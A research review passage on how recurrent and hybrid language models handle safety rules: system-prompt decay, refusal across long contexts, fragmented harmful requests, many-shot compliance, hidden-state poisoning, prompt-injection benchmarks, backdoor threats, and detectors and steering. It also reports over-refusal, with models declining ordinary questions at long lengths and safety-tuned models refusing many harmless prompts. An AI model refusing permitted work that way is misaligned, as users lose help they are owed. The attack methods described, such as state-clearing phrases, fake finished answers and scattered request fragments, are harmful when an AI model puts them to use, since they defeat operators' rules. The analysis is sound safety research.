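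Repeating the system prompt also creates security risks. The application must mark each copy as a system message and prevent text from users or documents from being mistaken for one, which is again the problem of prompt injection. Each copy also puts any secret in the system prompt closer to the reply. Kariyappa and Suh instructed their monitor to describe protected information only in general terms.

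For a model with bounded memory, it should matter whether the late message restates the rule or only refers to it. A purely recurrent model that has lost a 50-dollar refund limit can use a fresh copy of the limit, but it can't recover the limit from a reminder to obey the operator. In a hybrid, a reminder might be enough, because it could direct the attention layers to the original text in the cache. Testing both kinds of message would help researchers find out why a model broke a rule. If only the full copy helps, the model had probably lost the rule or could no longer reach it. If the reminder also works, the rule was still available but the model wasn't applying it.

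## Refusal as the context grows

A model with bounded memory can lose text it needs to recognize harm, but it cannot lose refusal behavior learned in training. The effect on refusal therefore depends on where the harmful request appears in the context and whether the rule against it comes from training or the system prompt.

### What a fixed-size state predicts

If a user pastes in a long novel and then asks how to make a nerve agent, the model can recognize the harm from the last sentence alone, so bounded memory should do little to weaken refusal and might even help. In softmax attention, the request shares attention with every token of the novel. If the request has 20 tokens, and an attention head scores each of them 5 points above the novel's tokens, the request gets 75% of that head's attention after 1,000 tokens of the novel and 3% after 100,000. A recurrent layer whose state decays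 at a steady rate has lost most of the novel by the time it reads the request, so the request's share of the state hardly depends on the novel's length.

A long text can push a model's recurrent state outside the range it reached in training. Deng and colleagues trained a Gated DeltaNet hybrid on 4,096-token texts, and its predictions failed on longer inputs. A model in that condition may be unreliable at everything, including refusal. Refusal could also fail at lengths that pretraining covered if post-training included refusals only in short conversations.

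The harmful material may instead be far back, or spread over many messages. Suppose a user asks about separate steps of a dangerous procedure over two hundred messages, then asks the assistant to put them together. A purely recurrent model that has lost the early messages lacks both the grounds to refuse and the details needed to comply. The greater danger is a model that can retrieve the steps but fails to identify the procedure they form. Hybrids might be prone to this. Their attention layers can retrieve exact text on request, while in the small hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested, persona and reply language depended mostly on the recurrent state. If caution also depends mostly on that state, it could fade while the details remain available, but this is a guess because the study did not test refusal.

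Finally, the policy may exist only in the system prompt. A hospital might tell its assistant not to give medication doses to anyone except verified nurses. A recurrent state can lose this rule, or part of it, like any other operator's rule. The assistant might then give doses to patients if it loses the restriction, or refuse nurses if it loses the exception.

### Harmful requests with long documents

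Most measurements come from transformers. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,543 texts, averaging 5,424 words, with an instruction likely to elicit an unsafe reply, such as a question about how to make colleagues more anxious. It tested 16 models, and none of the eight open ones is a hybrid. Llama 3.1 8B replied safely to 74.2% of the instructions on their own but scored 13.4% with the texts. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%.

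The scoring exaggerates the drop. When a text was included, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and both replies had to be safe. If the two replies failed independently, this rule alone would lower Claude's score to 80.8%. The same calculation gives 55% for Llama, so the rule can't explain most of Llama's decline.

Length was only part of the cause. In a smaller test with texts of different lengths, two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. Texts related to the harmful topic reduced safety more than unrelated texts or random words of the same length.

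Guardrails are separate classifiers that check text for harmful content, so researchers can use them to study recognition apart from refusal. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations. On average, these detected 76% of the harmful passages in 256-word inputs and 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words. When the whole input consisted of copies of the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmful text being a smaller share of the input. In six guardrails with full attention, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. Removing everything except that passage raised detection from 48% to 70%.

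Whether a recurrent guardrail fails should depend more on the distance between the harmful passage and the end of the input than on the passage's share of the input. An effect similar to the dilution in guardrails also occurs inside chat models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that longer reasoning text weakens the internal refusal signal in transformers and draws attention away from the harmful request.

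Long contexts can also make a model refuse too much. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on a question with a false premise, which a good reply would correct. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 14% at 16,000, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. This made Haiku much less useful, though the rate at which models accepted the false premise stayed near zero at every length. The paper also tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably a hybrid, whose refusals varied with the format of the prompt.

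### Agents with a task far back in the context

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) asked agents to carry out 44 harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, with simulated tools. The researchers added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description, and up to 800,000 for one model, so the harmful request was far back in the context when the agent began to act.

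The effect of padding on refusal rates varied by model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding, nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens, and a smaller share than that with 800,000. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. At 200,000 tokens, its rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the original rate according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then much more often near its 128,000-token limit. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

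The agents became less competent as the context grew, so a lower refusal rate did not necessarily make them more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok could no longer complete even the harmless versions of the tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had fallen from 80% to 40%. Higher refusal rates are also hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and a few came only after the agent had started the task.

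GPT-4.1-nano and Grok kept more of their ability to carry out the task when the padding came before it rather than after it. A harmful request may therefore be more dangerous at the end of a long context than at the beginning, even if the model refuses equally often in both cases. The difference should be larger for a purely recurrent agent, because it could lose the task description entirely.

### Harm that a model has to infer

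The most useful test for bounded memory compares harmful requests stated in full with requests that the model has to piece together. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four fragments and scattered the fragments through the text of a book. They ended with a neutral question asking the model to combine the information. In a control condition, the full request appeared in one place in the book.

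The 15 models tested include one known hybrid, Qwen3-Next-80B. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not fulfil the harmful request. The figures for inferred requests are averages over the three ways of splitting.

| Model | Stated, no book | Stated, 16,000 tokens | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no book | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
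| Qwen3-Next-80B (hybrid) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100 | 100 | 99 | 58 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Average of all 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 | 56 | 43 | 42 |

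Most models remained safe when the request was stated in full, although Gemini 3 Flash did not. When the models had to infer the request, they were much less safe, and long contexts usually made this worse.

The hybrid is an exception. It was safe in every case where the request was stated in full, and its score on inferred requests rose from 44% to 60% as the context grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only other model with a clear rise, from 8% to 22%. The hybrid's score changed most on four-fragment requests, rising from 29% without the book to 64% at 64,000 tokens. Its weakest results came from the shortest contexts, where its memory had almost nothing to hold. This suggests that training, not recurrence, caused them.

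Qwen3-Next's score may have risen because the model became more cautious in long contexts or because it became worse at finding and combining the fragments, since that failure also earns a safe score. Fu and colleagues checked for this in three other models by giving them harmless procedures in the same fragmented form. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b put together at least 95% of these correctly but was safe on only 40% of the four-fragment harmful requests, so it could usually combine the fragments but often failed to refuse. The same check on Qwen3-Next would show which explanation is correct.

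Scores for requests stated in full have the same weakness. When gpt-oss-20b had to find a complete harmless request, its accuracy fell from 95% without the book to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Some of the nearly perfect safety scores may therefore come from models that never found the harmful request.

Longer reasoning helped. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b was safe on 12% of inferred requests with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests why. With low effort, the model usually combined the fragments but didn't recognize the result as harmful. Reasoning could also help a recurrent model because writing the fragments out next to each other puts them back into the recent context, though this would only work for fragments the model had not yet lost.

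More safety training also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. Two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model became much safer on inferred requests, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%.

### Refusal policies in the system prompt

The system-prompt experiments in the previous section are the best available evidence on refusal policies that exist only in the context. In *Governance Decay*, agents mainly broke organization-specific rules, and a hospital's rule about nurses is a rule of this kind.

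Losing the system prompt could also affect refusals that the prompt never mentions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven transformers ordinary system prompts that described a personality, such as a conscientious one. All seven refused every plain harmful request under every prompt, but their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal training, changed greatly. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 2% of the time without a system prompt and up to 58% of the time with one. A different attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 54% of the time without a system prompt and as low as 2% of the time with one.

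Park and colleagues did not vary the length of the context. If their result applies to recurrent models, a model that gradually loses its system prompt should keep refusing plain harmful requests, but its resistance to jailbreaks could rise or fall. A developer who tests a chatbot only at the start of a conversation would miss any change in that resistance.

### Many examples of compliance

A long context also gives a model more examples to imitate. If a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to comply with the next one. Fu and colleagues cite later work suggesting that length itself contributes, because even harmless or meaningless repetitions had an effect. Newer models seem to resist these attacks better. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), attacks with many examples never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although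 a filter may have blocked some before they reached the model.

This works on a recurrent model only if the model can learn from examples in its context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that older recurrent networks could not, even with the same training data as a transformer that could. Mamba can learn this way. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) found that it refines its answers in ways similar to transformers, and *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) found it capable on a range of tasks but weak at those that require retrieval.

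A small state therefore offers little protection by itself. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) shows that Mamba can learn a numerical relationship by adjusting an estimate in its state after each example, without storing the examples. A tendency to comply should take up even less of the state than such an estimate.

Decay could still limit the effect. Suppose each example has 200 tokens and the state retains 99.9% of its content per token. The faded contributions of even an endless series of examples then add up to no more than five or six fresh ones. At 99.99%, the limit is about 50. The delta rule would also limit the effect of repetition, because a layer that already returns the right value for a key writes almost nothing new. Transformers may not gain much from very long series of examples either. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026)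 found that the benefit of extra translation examples levelled off between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, in models that accept up to a million.

With a fixed-size state, the same decay should reduce the benefit of adding hundreds of examples. But it could make the last few more influential, because it also weakens the system prompt and any earlier refusals in the conversation. In a hybrid, a pattern of compliance might work like a persona and influence the reply mainly through the recurrent state.

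The Mamba studies cited here concern harmless tasks, so they can't confirm this. To test it, an experimenter could vary the number of examples and insert harmless text between the last example and the harmful request. In a purely recurrent model, compliance should stop rising after fewer examples than in a transformer, and the inserted text should reduce compliance more.

### Appended sentences in Falcon-Mamba

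The closest test in a purely recurrent model measured harm detection. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful prompts from the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. When the classifier detects harm, their system steers the model towards refusal. They then appended harmless sentences to harmful prompts to test whether the classifier would still detect the harm.

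The original detector averaged its scores over all the tokens in the prompt, so appending harmless sentences lowered the average. It still worked with two appended sentences, but flagged only 81% of harmful prompts with four and 6% with eight. These prompts still scored far above harmless ones, about −4 compared with −24, so the main problem was the threshold. With a threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the detector flagged every harmful prompt tested, with up to 256 appended sentences. A second version, which gives more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, did the same.

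This shows that harm remains readable from the activations, but not that the model's state still holds the harmful request. Falcon-Mamba computes the activations for the harmful words when it processes them, and later text can't change those activations. The weighted detector uses these early scores directly, so it would detect harm even if the state had lost every trace of the request by the end. But the model has to generate its reply from the state left after the last sentence, without access to the early scores.

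The averaging detector provides slightly more evidence about memory, because with 256 appended sentences nearly all the scores it averages come from the harmless text. The average settled near 0, well above the typical score of a harmless prompt. The state may have retained some information about the harmful request, or the added sentences may score higher than the harmless prompts used for comparison. Appending the same sentences to a harmless request would help distinguish these explanations.

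Readable harm does not necessarily lead to refusal either. With eight appended sentences, the harmful prompts still scored well above harmless ones, but the original detector rarely fired, and 90% of the attacks succeeded. These prompts probably also contained a jailbreak, since Falcon-Mamba complies with only about 10% of plain harmful requests. The added sentences may therefore not have weakened refusal at all. Testing this would require switching off the detector, placing plain harmful requests at different distances from the end of the context, and counting how often the model refuses.

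## Prompt injection in Mamba, hybrid and transformer models compared

Prompt injection can give a model new instructions or make it lose the old ones. Any language model may follow new instructions, but losing the old ones should be a bigger problem for recurrent models than for transformers, whose cache keeps every entry. The most carefully matched comparison of architectures found that neither transformers nor Mamba models are consistently safer. Other work found that short inserted text can damage Mamba's recall, but its evidence that hybrids share this weakness is much less convincing.

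### Nine models matched by training data

Training one model of each design on the same data would separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size, data and post-training, but most researchers can't afford to do this. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, instead looked for existing models that came close to this setup and found nine, in three groups.

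| Training data | Parameters | Transformers | Models with a recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.7–2.8B | Pythia, Transformer++ | Mamba, Mamba-2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention |
| RefinedWeb | 7B | Falcon | Falcon-Mamba |
| Llama's (undisclosed) | 3B | Llama 3.2 | Llamba, a Mamba-2 model converted from Llama |

Models within a group can still differ in details such as optimization settings. But if Mamba models did worse in all three groups, which differ in developer and data, architecture would be a more likely cause than any one training setup.

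The attack prompts came from Garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Llewellyn and colleagues ran each prompt 25 times, because a model that picks its words partly at random may resist an attack once and fail the next time. Many of Garak's prompts are near-copies of each other, which distorts a simple average of their success rates. Suppose eight of ten prompts are versions of one question and succeed 90% of the time, while the other two cover separate topics and never succeed. The simple average is 72%, but the average over the three topics is 30%.

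Their Bayesian model therefore groups prompts by meaning, estimates a success rate for each group and averages over the groups. It treats the number of groups as unknown. It produces a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold. In tests on two of the language models, grouping improved the predictions for unseen prompts on all four attacks.

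The attack closest to prompt injection hides an instruction in a passage that the model has to translate. Transformers generally resisted it better than the other models. They also invented software packages less often when asked to write JavaScript code, which matters because an attacker could publish harmful code under an invented name. Transformer++ was an exception and did comparatively badly on both tests.

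The pattern reversed when prompts asked a model to repeat a word forever, which can make it start producing other text, including memorized training data. Transformers were more vulnerable in all three groups, though Pythia only slightly, and Transformer++ was again an exception. Any output other than repetition or refusal counted as a successful attack, so a success does not prove that the model leaked training data.

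The remaining attack is meant to make the model output control codes that can disrupt the software displaying its answer. Mamba was slightly more vulnerable than the other models trained on the Pile, and Falcon-Mamba was more vulnerable than Falcon. For Mamba-2, the intervals overlapped too much to tell whether it was more vulnerable.

Transformer++ and Pythia are both transformers with about the same size and training data, yet they behaved differently on several attacks. This is a reason for caution about all these patterns, because some of the gap between Pythia and Mamba may have nothing to do with recurrence.

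Llewellyn and colleagues also compared the robustness of the same nine models taking mathematical ability into account, as a company might when choosing among equally capable models. Among models of middling ability, those with any Mamba-2 component were the most vulnerable to the hidden instruction. Llamba resisted the repetition and control-code attacks better than similarly able models but invented packages more often. Falcon-Mamba was the best at mathematics and about average in robustness, but it was the worst of the nine on control codes.

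These results are weak evidence about the instruction hierarchy, because most of the models are base models that never learned it. The translation test measures how easily embedded text diverts a model, but a developer would normally train the model to resist this before release. The prompts are also short, so the size of the recurrent state should hardly matter.

### How inserted text can clear a recurrent state

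Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, studied attacks on memory itself. Mamba updates its state by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, with Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA)

The numbers in A are negative, so a token that produces a large step size Δₜ makes Aₜ small and clears much of the old state. An attacker can insert such tokens to make the layer lose information within a few steps that would otherwise decay much more slowly.

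Suppose the attacker inserts L tokens, and each multiplies the size of the old state by at most ρ, a number below 1. At most ρᴸ‖h‖ of the old state is then left, where ‖h‖ is its original size. If the last token adds new content of size m, the new content outweighs the old once

L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

For example, if the old state is 100 times as large as the new content, seven tokens are enough at ρ = 0.5 and 44 at ρ = 0.9.

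The same derivation works for Mamba-2, which uses one retention factor per head. One token can therefore clear a head's whole state evenly, but an attacker has to find text that does this in many heads at once.

The derivation doesn't show that such attacks are practical. In Mamba-2, every token shrinks the old state at least slightly, so any long enough text satisfies the condition, even if it is harmless. Whether an attack is practical depends on how small real tokens can make ρ, which only experiments can determine. Old content may also remain readable after it becomes smaller than the new content, if the two lie in different directions within the state.

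In one experiment, six tokens inserted after a scientific abstract left Mamba's first-layer state pointing in almost the same direction as if the model had processed only those six tokens (cosine similarity 0.997). However, most of the inputs that cleared the first layer even more thoroughly damaged recall less than ordinary English sentences did. Le Mercier and colleagues concluded that clearing the first layer is not enough to damage recall.

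### Recall after an inserted phrase

The RoBench-25 benchmark uses the abstracts of 120 recent machine-learning papers. The model reads one abstract, then an inserted phrase and six unrelated abstracts, and answers two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score is twice the accuracy, minus one, with negative values set to zero, so guessing scores 0 and perfect recall scores 1.

The table shows results for seven phrases in ordinary language. The averages are computed from the individual scores in the paper. In the rows marked "reminder", the prompt also included an instruction just before the questions to remember the first abstract, identified by its title.

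| Model | No inserted phrase | Average over seven phrases | Worst phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Mamba-2.8b, reminder | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b, reminder | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-2.8b (transformer) | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid, 52B) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (hybrid, 30B), reminder | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

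Without the reminder, Mamba lost 62% of its score on average. This percentage is large because Mamba was not good at the task to begin with. Its accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. In a test over all prompt formats, five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5 to 8 percentage points, while the other two lowered it by less than 2 points.

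Pythia would be the ideal comparison because it has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it performed close to chance even without an attack, so an attack could hardly make it worse. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3, which made almost no mistakes under any phrase. However, SmolLM3 is instruction-trained and Mamba-2.8b isn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size and ability. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which Bosco and Srinivasan used in their refusal experiments, would be a candidate, although it is more than twice as large.

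Inserting a line that looked like a finished answer and stated that the earlier text had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points. A nearly identical line stating that the text had been safely kept still lowered it by 5.4 points, so most of the drop did not depend on being told to forget. Mamba may instead have processed the line as the end of one exchange and cleared its state for the next, as selective forgetting is meant to do.

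The reminder raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165, a larger gain than it brought without an attack. If the phrases had erased the abstract completely, the reminder should not have helped, unless some answers could be guessed from the title. At least part of the abstract's content probably survived in a form Mamba could not easily use.

Some phrases lowered Mamba-2's score and others raised it, but all the scores were close to guessing. A wider automated search tried 95 phrases and found 37 that brought the score to zero. The score without an attack corresponds to an accuracy of only 56%, so this is a fall of about 6 to 10 percentage points. Picking the worst of many phrases somewhat exaggerates the damage, but 37 failures with a similar structure are too many to be luck.

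Both hybrids were affected far less. Jamba's score barely fell, although seven of every eight layers in it are Mamba layers. Nemotron-3-Nano, with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, matched or exceeded its normal score on six phrases, but one phrase lowered its accuracy from about 95% to 84%. That phrase, which explicitly orders the model to disregard everything above it, hardly affected the original Mamba. Nemotron has instruction training, so it may simply have been following the order.

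These results fit the earlier evidence that hybrids retrieve facts through attention. None of the tests replaced the abstract with an operator's rule, so they don't show how inserted text would affect a rule about language or style, which small hybrids carry mainly in the recurrent state. The prompts were also under about 2,000 tokens, so the tests don't show what happens late in a long conversation.

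### Jamba's collapse and a scoring error

Jamba's score on RoBench-25 did fall to zero in one case, when the input contained a special end-of-text token, which marks where a document stops. But the same input also reduced Pythia's score to zero, and Pythia has no recurrent state to clear. SmolLM3 and two instruction-trained Llama models resisted the input, and the token on its own did not harm Mamba-2 or Nemotron-3-Nano. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that the failure is probably not specific to recurrent memory. It may depend on how each model learned to treat the token.

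An operator can also defend against this input more easily than ordinary sentences. The chat software can prevent user and document text from being read as special tokens, as it must already do for role markers.

Some of the most extreme scores came from an error in the scoring program. With certain phrases, the program cut off the first letter of each answer, so "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. Because of this error, one of the seven phrases seemed to reduce Mamba's accuracy to zero. With the error fixed, Mamba's accuracy with that phrase was 59.7%, compared with 61.5% without any phrase. The same error affected the answers of three transformers.

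The error also distorted the results of the automated search. Of the 146 phrases it tried on Mamba, 38 scored near zero only because of the missing letter. The revised paper marks Mamba's score of zero with the end-of-text token alone as another such case. Near-zero accuracy on a true-or-false test is always suspicious, because a model that had forgotten everything would still be right about half the time.

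### Injected tasks in Jamba and Llama

The best evidence that a large hybrid is vulnerable comes from a different benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injections. It gives the model a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, and places a competing task from the attacker in the text the model works on. Le Mercier and colleagues used three kinds of task to compare Jamba with two Llama transformers, all three of them instruction-tuned. The table shows the attack success value, which is higher when the attacker's task succeeds more often.

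| What precedes the attacker's task | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| An order to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| A fake finished answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All of these combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined attack resembles the phrases that damaged Mamba's recall. Compared with the attacker's task alone, it raised the success value by 52% in Jamba and 27% in the smaller Llama, but lowered it by 39% in the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence that clearing the recurrent state makes prompt injection more effective in hybrids.

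The individual rows are less clear. The larger Llama did well against the combined attack because the attack includes an order to ignore earlier text, which by itself halved the success value. The model has probably learned to treat such orders as suspicious. This shows a difference in training and is not evidence of whether the combined attack cleared Jamba's state.

The fake finished answer should be a better test, since that kind of text caused much of Mamba's loss of recall. It raised the success value by a factor of 1.46 in both Jamba and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Jamba's absolute increase was larger (0.22 against 0.13), but Jamba also started from a higher value. The smaller Llama became slightly less vulnerable. If cleared states were the main cause, a pure transformer should not show the same relative increase as a hybrid.

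Jamba was also the most vulnerable model when nothing preceded the attacker's task, so it may just have had weaker training against prompt injection. The three models differ in size, data, developer and post-training. The standard deviations, from 0.06 to 0.18, are as large as many of the differences in the table.

Clearing the recurrent state could still be part of the explanation. In Afendulev and colleagues' experiments, a smaller Jamba model followed instructions about the reply language mainly through its recurrent state. If Jamba-1.7-Mini represents its current task in the same way, text that clears the state could make it drop the task even though the original wording stays in the cache. An experimenter could test this by saving the state just before the inserted phrase and restoring it just after, before the model processes the attacker's task. If Jamba then resisted the attack as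 well as it does without the phrase, the damaged state would be the cause. If it still followed the attacker's task, the phrase must be working through the attention layers.

### Threats that remain predictions

In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, Parmar (2026) lists many more ways to attack a recurrent state. An attacker might flood it with unpredictable text until it loses an earlier fact, or manipulate the step size so that the layer stops storing new information. A malicious developer could train in a backdoor whose trigger leaves a trace in the state and takes effect thousands of tokens later. Even without an attacker, one customer's conversation could influence another's if careless software fails to reset the state between them.

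Parmar tested some of these ideas, but on a small stand-in model without Mamba's input-dependent step size. Flooding the stand-in's state caused no forgetting. In the step-size test, attempts to freeze the state, attempts to erase it and random changes all gave identical results, as expected for a model with no input-dependent step size to attack. We can't infer from either result whether the attacks would work on Mamba.

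One experiment did find an effect in a small state-space model that read artificial DNA sequences. Changing 50 carefully chosen positions disturbed the state at 52% of the steps, compared with 9% for random changes. This shows that an attacker can target a recurrent state, but it doesn't show that an attacker can make a chatbot drop its system prompt.

Parmar also argues that hybrids are exposed to more attacks than either parent design because they inherit the weaknesses of both. More attacks are possible, but the attention and state-space layers can also compensate for each other, as they apparently did when Jamba and Nemotron-3-Nano answered questions correctly after phrases that hurt Mamba's performance. Whether a hybrid is safer depends on which layers carry the information the attacker wants to remove.

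### Detecting attacks from internal activity

Two papers each propose a defence that looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. Both report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100%.

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) presents a filter that checks documents before they reach the main model. A separate Mamba model processes each document, and a classifier based on decision trees uses the Mamba model's activations to label every token as harmless or malicious. Because the filter is separate, an operator can put it in front of any model, including a hybrid or a transformer.

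CLASP was trained and tested on 2,483 résumés, which applicants have a motive to use to manipulate the reader. Each résumé appeared in three versions: the original, one with up to two attack phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same places. The harmless phrases keep the classifier from learning to treat all inserted text as an attack.

| Test | F1 for whole documents |
|---|---|
| Attack phrases seen in training, new résumés | 99.3% |
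| One phrase left out of training | 96.9% |
| A whole family of phrases left out, average of three | 91.6% |
| The worst of those three families | 82.2% |

The token-level F1 score was 95.9% on familiar phrases. The results on new families matter most because attackers can invent new wording. Even these results may be optimistic, since Le Mercier and colleagues report each score at the alarm threshold that gave the best F1, and an operator facing an unknown attack would not know that threshold.

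The scores also depend on the assumption that a third of documents contain an attack. In the worst family, CLASP caught 83% of the attacked résumés and wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones. If only 100 of 10,000 résumés contained an attack, it would catch about 83 and raise roughly 900 false alarms. Common features of résumés, such as semicolons and the word "I", triggered many of its errors. The developers want a person to review every flagged document, because automatic rejection could penalize applicants for their writing style.

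The CLASP paper did not test attackers who know about the filter and try to evade it, or documents other than résumés. CLASP is also slow for long contexts. At 1,032 tokens per second, it would need 97 seconds to check a 100,000-token document.

It isn't clear whether CLASP detects memory loss or just typical attack wording. It builds on the finding that some phrases produce unusually large activations in Mamba's middle layers. In the RoBench-25 study, Le Mercier and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between the size of these activations in one layer and recall. But this figure appears to depend on the score of zero that came from the missing letter. The phrase with that score produces the largest activations of the seven, but when scored correctly it hardly affects recall. With the corrected scores and published activations, the correlation is only −0.1 to −0.2, or −0.7 to −0.9 if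 that phrase is excluded. CLASP counts a shorter version of the same phrase as an attack. Flagging it may still be sensible, but a flag doesn't mean that the state has lost information.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes measuring forgetting more directly, by monitoring the largest retention factor in Mamba's state update. If even the best-preserved part of the state is shrinking quickly, the model must be losing its memory. An attack with full access to a 130-million-parameter Mamba model lowered this factor from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy on a recall task from 72% to 20%. At a constant factor of 0.32, about a hundred-thousandth of the old state would remain after ten tokens.

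The full version combines measurements from all 24 layers. It reached an F1 score of 0.961 and raised false alarms on 6% of harmless prompts. Its F1 score fell to 0.842 against an attacker who knew how it worked and imitated normal measurements. It scored 0.891 on Zamba2, a hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters, against attacks developed on the small Mamba model. Monitoring slowed the small model by about 15%.

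A version that monitored only one layer scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on three sizes of Mamba and raised false alarms on about 70% of harmless prompts. A detector that flagged everything would have done better, scoring 0.67, because half the prompts in those tests were attacks.

Those tests also raise doubts about the main result. The "attacks" were prompts with their words shuffled, and they barely changed the retention factor, which was 0.9090 for attacks and 0.9086 for normal text in the smallest model. Bonetto says the main test followed the same protocol, so the full detector may have learned to recognize scrambled text. In a control experiment with the transformer GPT-2, a classifier that used only the words also separated attacks from harmless prompts perfectly. Bonetto drew no conclusion about architecture from that control.

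Some of the other figures are hard to believe. The paper reports that the same small Mamba model solves 61% of grade-school mathematics problems and 48% of programming tasks before any attack, while base models of that size and generation solve almost none. Someone should reproduce the detection results before an operator relies on them.

A monitor of this kind could help a purely recurrent model by warning when the system prompt may be gone, so that the software can insert it again. Neither paper tested this. In a hybrid, it would still leave ordinary prompt injection unsolved, since Jamba's attack success value was already 0.490 when the attacker's task came with no special phrase.

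## Do refusal probes and steering carry over from transformers?

Safety researchers often study a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, as well as its text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to detect something, such as whether a request is harmful. Steering changes a model's behaviour at run time by adding a vector to its activations. Researchers developed both methods mainly on transformers, but tests on recurrent models and a few hybrids suggest that they also work on those models with some adjustment. Methods that read or change attention weights are harder to transfer because recurrent layers have none.

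### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three transformer interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The steering experiments used pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, where one answer showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request, and the other did not. The steering vector is the average activation on answers with the behaviour minus the average on answers without it. Adding the vector should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

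At the most responsive layer, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 15 percentage points in a Mamba model and by up to 20 in BTLM, a transformer pretrained on the same data. Refusal hardly changed in either model. Among the larger models, steering affected refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2, although RWKV responded more consistently across layers.

This is weak evidence that recurrent models resist refusal steering, because the ones tested may have had little refusal behaviour to strengthen. Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned Mamba, BTLM and RWKV on general chat data, while Meta had trained the chat version of Llama 2 extensively to refuse.

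Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state, using a vector computed from states instead of activations. This worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the activations together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the separate effects, probably because steering the activations already changes the state.

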